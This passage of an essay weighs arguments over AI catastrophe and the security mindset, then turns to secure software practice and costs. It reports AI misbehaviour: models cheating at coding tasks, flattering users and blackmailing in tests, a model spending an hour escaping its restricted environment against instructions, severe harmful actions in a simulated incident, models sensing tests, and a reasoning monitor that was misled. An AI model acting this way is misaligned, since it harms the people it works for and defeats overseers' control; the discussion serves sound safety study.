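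Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, replied that the book makes no testable predictions about the AI systems that exist now. The three have a stake in the answer, because they co-founded the AI company Mechanize and, as they say at the start, critics accuse them of helping to destroy the world. They point out that millions of people use AI every day without catching it in a plot. They argue that anyone could be hiding a murderous motive, even a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office, but we don't believe it without specific evidence.

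The book's online appendix lists evidence that AIs have "alien drives", including models that cheated at programming, flattered their users or used blackmail in a test. Barnett and colleagues answer that these are all recognisably human failings. That is a fair point against the word "alien", but it is less reassuring than they suggest. As one reader of the essay noted, a person who became superintelligent might also be very dangerous, just because she wanted things that other people don't.

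They also dismiss the strange behaviour that jailbreaks produce, because they see no reason to expect future AIs to work where someone chooses their inputs to cause trouble. This is the weakest part of their case, because attackers already choose such inputs for AI agents, and more capable agents will have access to more things worth stealing.

Their better argument is that AIs will probably pass through a long period in which they can resist control in some circumstances but not others, as a company like Microsoft can today. During that period, developers could watch what goes wrong and correct it. OpenAI made its models more obedient this way from GPT-1 to GPT-5, patching problems in one version after another without a single solution to alignment. Christiano had made a related criticism, that Yudkowsky moves too easily from "the critical attempt must succeed" to "nothing learned before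 it will help".

Defenders of the book reply that some arguments are logical and need no experiment. Another reader observed that dangerous deception might not appear until AIs are very capable, and that when researchers produce it earlier, critics call the experiment artificial. Yudkowsky has said that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it. We can predict that a grandmaster will beat a beginner without knowing any of the moves. But we know that from thousands of earlier games, and nobody has a comparable record for superintelligent AI.

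The events of 2026 partly supported each side. Barnett and colleagues had said that the most plausible risks were those with direct precedents, such as reward hacking. Anthropic traced its incidents to two failings it had already described in milder forms, a willingness to take harmful actions to finish a task and a habit of interpreting evidence to justify continuing. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

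However, Anthropic's tests before release had not shown that the problem was so severe. The company had seen the mild form and still didn't foresee the serious one, although no sudden jump in ability separated them. This is a smaller version of the danger described in the book. In this case people could investigate and make repairs afterwards, and the dispute is about whether they will always be able to.

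After a serious incident in 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its models could find and exploit weaknesses across several computer systems if safeguards were inadequate. It then set stricter requirements for alignment throughout training, isolated its test environments more thoroughly and spent more on monitoring. Pope had predicted that problems with new models would mostly be "ordinary engineering challenges", and OpenAI responded as an engineering company would to such a challenge. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the changes but didn't see how OpenAI could solve the harder problems ahead by treating them as ordinary engineering, even if it became far better at that.

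### Does one bug imply five more?

Some of this disagreement can be tested. After leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, the researcher Thomas Kwa suggested that the remaining difference between MIRI and the most worried people at those companies was largely the security mindset. He thought its adoption might depend on whether it proved useful in everyday machine learning. He asked whether one bug in an AI system would imply five more, whether simpler, understandable systems would be more robust, and whether building them would be practical.

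The comparison has mostly held so far for bugs. Zeng and colleagues reported that agents that found one way to cheat on a computer task often found several. At Anthropic, the same two failings recurred across different models. In *V&V takes on OpenAI's long-horizon incidents* (2026), Hollander describes a model instructed to post its results only on the company's internal chat. The instructions for the benchmark it was working on were to post publicly, and the model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment to do so. OpenAI's published rules for its models already covered conflicts of this kind. Its public test suite had 47 prompts for the general rule about whose instructions come first, but none for the clause that fits this case or for six others about side effects and asking before an irreversible step. OpenAI also has private tests, so the gap may be smaller than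 it looks, but this one failure is a good reason to check the other six clauses.

Serious incidents, however, didn't multiply. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and found nothing comparable to the four cases it already knew about. Those four came from seven runs, or about one transcript in 69 million. By Pope's way of counting, that is far better than 99%. But when researchers recreated the circumstances, Mythos 5 misbehaved about 80% of the time. The rate in the transcripts was tiny mainly because those circumstances hardly ever arose. A configuration error caused them, with no attacker involved.

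A shortage of new bugs can be misleading in other ways. In *When is misalignment just a bug* (2026), Hollander argues that most of the misbehaviour seen today can be found and fixed like any other bug. But when testers stop finding new problems, he thinks it may be because little risk remains, because they keep repeating the same kinds of test, or because the AI is adapting to the tests. Current models often suspect they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they behave elsewhere.

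The evidence supports the security mindset's preference for simplicity in the software around a model, but not yet in the model itself. CaMeL's interpreter and the isolated graders both worked by giving the AI fewer ways to do harm. Nobody has a simple, well-understood model as capable as Claude to compare it with, and the improvements in Claude came from different training. According to Hollander, Anthropic found that showing a model examples of good behaviour barely helped, but training it on documents about its principles, together with fictional stories, cut misbehaviour to less than a third. The gain survived a moderate amount of reinforcement learning. This fits Pope's view that values depend largely on the training data.

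The prospects for building a transparent model currently look poor. Anthropic looked for the cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning in its training and couldn't find a single one. Its researchers found only weak signs in the model's internal activity that its statements didn't match what it had computed. A monitor that read the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the situation as having no real stakes. Live monitors that could block actions caught this kind of behaviour reliably.

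Hollander proposes examining how a model develops as well as how it behaves once trained. He expects an AI would have to learn strategic deception in stages and would be clumsy at first. Developers could save copies throughout training, give each copy pairs of situations that differ only in whether anyone seems to be watching, and look for the point in training at which the model's behaviour starts to differ between the two. One reader doubted that such tests would help against a very capable AI, because the only difference that matters then is between a test and reality, which a test can't easily reproduce. Hollander agreed that his method would fail if the early copies could already recognise the test, or if the AI worked out how to deceive by reasoning during a task instead of learning it gradually in training.

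## Can the skill be taught, and can security be added late?

If training AI resembles computer security, somebody still has to apply the lessons inside a company with investors and a deadline. The second dialogue on MIRI's site is about such a company, which plans to send merchant drones to countries with poor markets. At least one reader took the company as a stand-in for an AI laboratory.

### Mr Topaz's timetable

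The company intends to start thinking about security and regulation once it has a prototype and a small pilot market. Amber finds this reasonable, because a plan made before anyone knows what the software looks like would turn out wrong. Coral replies that startups' business plans always turn out wrong too, but founders still need one because writing it shows which assumptions the company depends on and which to test first.

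Coral also denies that anyone can "add" security to a finished system. Amber imagines spending a couple of days putting a password check on every service that faces the internet. But an attacker who gets into one of those services can reach whatever it interacts with, so Coral wants the team to build those parts robustly too. The team would also have to leave features out. Coral says OpenBSD can't do a tenth of what Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, does, because OpenBSD's developers couldn't review that much code with the same care.

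Amber suggests that the investors appoint a special adviser. Coral thinks an outsider would have to win an argument to get each convenient service switched off, and would soon run out of influence. For a new secure operating system, Coral wants three experienced professionals working full time with high authority, one of them a cofounder.

Mr Topaz would also struggle to choose them. Coral borrows an idea from the investor and essayist Paul Graham, who argued that chief executives without taste in design can't tell which designers have it. She worries that leaders without the security mindset will hire somebody who only talks soberly about risk.

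She expects a secure version of a novel product to take at least 50% longer than a careless one, or two years longer, whichever is less. A one-year project would take at least 18 months, and a ten-year project at least 12 years. She calls this a very optimistic lower bound.

### Five times almost nothing

Amber would be happy to raise the project's chance of being secure from 0% to 10%. Coral answers that help usually multiplies the odds of success and doesn't add percentage points. If a project succeeds with probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p), and help that multiplies the odds by k changes the probability to

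kp / (1 − p + kp).

Coral puts the odds against Mr Topaz at 1,000,000:1 and supposes that a few tactful tips would improve them fivefold, to 200,000:1. His chance of success would rise from 0.0001% to 0.0005%. The same fivefold improvement would raise a project's chance from 15% to about 47%, because its odds would go from 15:85 to 75:85.

| Chance before | Chance after a fivefold improvement in the odds | Gain in percentage points |
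|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.0005% | 0.0004 |
| 1% | 4.8% | 3.8 |
| 15% | 47% | 32 |
| 31% | 69% | 38 |
| 50% | 83% | 33 |
| 95% | 99% | 4 |

A graph of the probability against the logarithm of the odds is an S-shaped **logistic curve**, nearly flat at both ends. The same help moves every project the same distance along the horizontal axis, but it raises the probability substantially only in the steep middle. So Amber should give ordinary advice to projects that already have a fair chance. For a nearly hopeless project, she should look for a change big enough to multiply the odds by many thousands, such as a different leader.

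The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on knowing the starting odds. Coral has never met the man and has only Amber's account of him. One reader of MIRI's dialogue asked whether Coral could make a million such predictions and be wrong only once. Suppose Amber thinks there is a 90% chance that Coral's figure is right and a 10% chance that the project really starts at 15%. The expected gain from the tips is then about 0.1 × 32, or 3.2 percentage points, which is 8,000 times the gain if Coral's figure were certain. Amber might still do more good elsewhere, but she would need strong evidence before treating the project as hopeless.

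### Is it a gift?

Coral regards both ordinary paranoia and the deeper mindset as talents separate from intelligence and programming ability. The reader who questioned her odds thought there was little evidence that the talent is innate. This reader had recently taken a computer security course, and the exam scores formed one hump, while a talent that people either have or lack might have produced two. That is also weak evidence, because a talent found in one student in a hundred wouldn't produce a visible second hump. Another commenter replied that Yudkowsky had wanted to state his view of the talent without defending it in detail.

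Kohno's course at the University of Washington doesn't settle whether the skill can be taught. The essay about it on the blog Schneier on Security describes what his students noticed but doesn't compare them with their earlier selves or with other students. The woman who wondered about the car dealership might have done so without the course.

In *Teaching Game Theory to Improve Adversarial Thinking*, Hamman, Hopkinson and colleagues tested cybersecurity students before and after two hours of basic game theory, the mathematical study of how people choose when the result depends on one another's choices. The students became significantly better at anticipating what other people would do.

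But a game theory problem usually lists each player's possible moves, and an attacker often wins by finding a move that wasn't on the defender's list. Hamman's textbook, *Invitation to Cybersecurity*, treats strategic reasoning as one part of adversarial thinking, alongside technical ability and unconventional perspectives. It says students can learn strategic reasoning relatively easily, and covers unconventional perspectives only in places. Schneier's SmartWater trick seems to belong with the unconventional perspectives, so the experiment does little to resolve his doubt about whether the mindset can be taught.

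Researchers also know little about how much the skill helps. Giboney et al. (2021), in *Measuring adversarial thinking in social engineering*, knew of no objective measurement of its benefits. Schoenmakers, Greene and colleagues (2023), in *The Security Mindset*, interviewed 21 professionals who strongly believed they had the mindset. The interviews suggested three connected habits: watching for anomalies, investigating them, and judging whether the flaws matter. These habits develop in different ways, so asking only whether someone has the mindset is probably too crude. Some interviewees also said the mindset had strained their mental health, personal relationships or dealings with colleagues.

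### Students who had to be asked

Coral says that people who don't show ordinary paranoia without prompting "cannot do security, period". Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues tested part of this claim in *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017). They gave 20 computer science students up to eight hours to write the registration code for a social network. They told ten students to store the passwords securely, and told the other ten that the study was about how easy certain programming tools were to use.

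None of the ten unprompted students stored the passwords securely. Of the ten who had been asked to, four met the researchers' standard for good industry practice, a fifth narrowly missed it, and three got no security points. Knowing about security didn't guarantee using it. One of the two students with the highest security expertise score, 23 out of 28, was in the unprompted group and got no security points. The student with the lowest expertise score, 8, met the standard, although that student's program didn't fully work.

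In an earlier pilot, some unprompted students went back to fix their code after seeing questions about password storage in the final survey. They could do the work but hadn't thought it was needed. So Coral is wrong if she means that a person who needs a reminder can never write secure code. But the students' problem was familiar and had a published answer, while Coral was talking about a new kind of product, for which nobody has written a reminder. Amber also reminded Mr Topaz, and he dismissed it.

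Coral's claim that people who lack the skill don't realise it is better supported. *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021) found that developers who stored passwords insecurely believed they were following best practice. It also cites a study in which freelance developers often used Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse, because they confused it with hashing.

### Adding it afterwards

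PayPal is the best-known apparent exception to Coral's rule about late security. The reader who criticised her odds pointed out that its founders didn't expect to have to deal with fraud, yet the company succeeded largely because it became good at stopping it. This is a good answer to the claim that a company is doomed if it starts without thinking about attackers, but a weaker answer to the claim about design. A payments company can block suspicious transactions without rebuilding the underlying system, and it can learn what to look for from each theft it discovers. We also hear less about payment startups that fraud destroyed.

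In 2005, Graham advised startups to ignore heavy-duty security at first, because the first version is mainly a way to find out what the product should be. That is close to Mr Topaz's plan, although Graham is the only investor Coral names as someone who might recognise the right kind of executive.

The same reader disputed Coral's claim that every part within an attacker's reach must be robust. Qubes, a security-focused operating system, runs programs in separate virtual machines, so that a break-in to one needn't affect the others. To a first approximation, only the hypervisor, the layer that keeps the machines apart, has to be correct. Another commenter replied that Qubes worked because its designers had put security first from the beginning and accepted slower graphics and a more awkward interface. Qubes also can't protect data inside the program an attacker has broken into. The first reader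 agreed that this supported Coral's advice to make security a goal from the start.

The commenter who defended Coral on Qubes offered Apple's iOS as a real counterexample, and had never expected a company that tended to favour convenience to make it so secure. Android's move to safer languages is a better documented example. Google made this design change years after launch, but could do it one component at a time, which suggests that security can be added late when a team can replace the cause of the problem piece by piece.

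### Losses a company can repay

A commenter who had worked for a firm that advised companies on fraud made the broader objection that spending far more to eliminate fraud would be a mistake unless losses were about to grow a hundredfold, which seemed unlikely. The commenter believed that fraud costs a typical large company a small fraction of its yearly budget, and that thieves already have most people's card details, yet few people lose much because banks refund the money. Someone else replied that a company that keeps finding small holes should be less sure that its losses will stay small.

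Coral accepts part of this argument. She thinks it is reasonable to fix bugs as they appear if the software can't destroy anything important. For the drones, she asks whether they carry only a limited share of the company's cash, whether the company could reimburse every customer after losing a whole day's goods, and whether staff check paper receipts daily so that they would notice a theft in time. Amber says the company meets none of these conditions.

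To see why the limit matters, suppose the company has 10,000 drones, each carrying $2,000. If unrelated thieves fool one drone in a thousand each day, it loses $20,000 a day, which it might accept as a cost of business. But all the drones run the same software. If somebody publishes a trick that works on every one, the company could lose $20 million in a day, a fifth of what it raised, and it could not have predicted this from its record of small losses.

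When a company can afford the loss from data breaches, tolerating them can be rational for the company but bad for everyone else, because much of the cost falls on consumers. In a LessWrong post, elspood gives the example of TJX, which suffered one of the largest data breaches in history and paid millions of dollars in fines, but whose share price quickly recovered. Schneier has proposed making software companies legally liable for this reason. elspood doubts that liability would work for advanced AI, because the worst failure would leave nobody to compensate.

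### What managers reward

In elspood's experience, the best predictor of an organisation's security defects was how strongly its leaders supported security, which elspood equates with incentives. Speeches by the chief executive helped a little. Bonuses for leaders whose teams had few defects and fixed them quickly also helped. elspood offers no figures, and companies that reward security may differ from others in many ways. A bonus for having few defects can also reward people for not looking for them, so a company that pays one needs someone independent to look.

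elspood found the mindset hard to cultivate in most engineers, which supports Schneier, but one or two security "champions" in a team greatly improved its chances. Teams also had to write at least three "abuser stories" for every new feature, each describing how someone might misuse it. What if a customer orders 2^64 + 1 items, or pays −$100 and asks for a refund? This gives engineers the kind of prompt that Naiakshina and colleagues' students needed, and it doesn't require every engineer to have a rare talent. It is mostly a way of teaching ordinary paranoia, though. The champions still have to notice when several stories share a cause.

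One commenter on MIRI's dialogue describes how a medical equipment maker learned to recognise security expertise. The company put a loyal developer turned manager in charge of security, though he wasn't yet an expert. It paid for consultants, training and hacker conferences, and some of that money went on failures. After several years he could judge consultants' work and hire real professionals. So leaders who lack the skill may be able to develop someone whose judgement they can trust, if they have several years to do it.

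The same commenter described a second company that tried this. Its security staff eventually left because they had too little influence, as Coral would have predicted. Her demand for a cofounder may be excessive for an established firm, but elspood's champions probably depended on managers who would back them when a deadline was at risk.

### Does careful have to mean slower?

Most published estimates support Coral's claim that security takes extra effort, but they vary enormously. Boehm and Venson (2020), in *Secure Software Development Levels and Costs*, asked specialists how much more effort the most rigorous level of security practice takes than the least rigorous. The median answers from 14 specialists were 1.5 times as much for requirements and design, 1.4 for coding and 1.75 for testing and review. The product of these medians is about 3.7, but the product of the mean answers is more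 than ten, so a few specialists must have expected far more effort.

Coral's extra 50% is a lower bound, so it is consistent with the 270% that the specialists' median answers imply. The two figures are not directly comparable, though, because Coral's is for time and the specialists were estimating effort, and a company in a hurry can hire more people. In *Challenges in Developing Secure Software* (2025), people in the German software industry also mentioned cost more often than any other obstacle.

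Some reports suggest that security need not make development slower or more expensive. Boehm and Colbert (2004), in *Costing the Development of Secure Systems*, cite one estimate of an eightfold cost increase, but also a 2002 report by Hall and Chapman of lower overall costs. The Hacker News quotes Vander Stoep as saying of Rust in Android that "the safer path is now also the faster one".

Amber suggests that good security practice might get a product to market sooner. Coral replies that if everyone has the same tools, any fast way of working carefully can become an even faster way of working carelessly. That is true of steps such as a review or a proof, which a team can skip even if it uses Rust. It is less true of Rust's memory checks, because a programmer who wants to avoid them has to write unsafe code or go back to C++, and Google's figures suggest that C++ changes take longer to review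 and are rolled back more often.

A team can skip AI-written proofs, such as those Claude produced for 123 libraries, so Coral's reply applies to them. But such proofs may make the delay matter less. Suppose a careless product takes 24 months to build and the careful work adds 12. If AI makes both ten times faster, the secure version still takes 50% longer, but the careless rival's lead shrinks from a year to about five weeks. If AI speeds up the careful work more than the rest, the lead shrinks further. Many companies could accept a five-week delay, though a company that expected the first to finish to win everything might not.

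If AI made rewriting software cheap, that would more directly weaken the rule against adding security late. Mr Topaz could build his prototype, learn what customers want, and have AI rebuild the whole system around a safer design. He would have to do this before thieves found the first version, and customers might already rely on features that the safer design had to drop. He would also have to remember to ask for the safer design. In Naiakshina and colleagues' experiment, five of the unprompted students had a ready-made tool for storing passwords securely, and none of them used it. The researchers found no popular framework that stored passwords securely by default, but an AI coding tool could do so.
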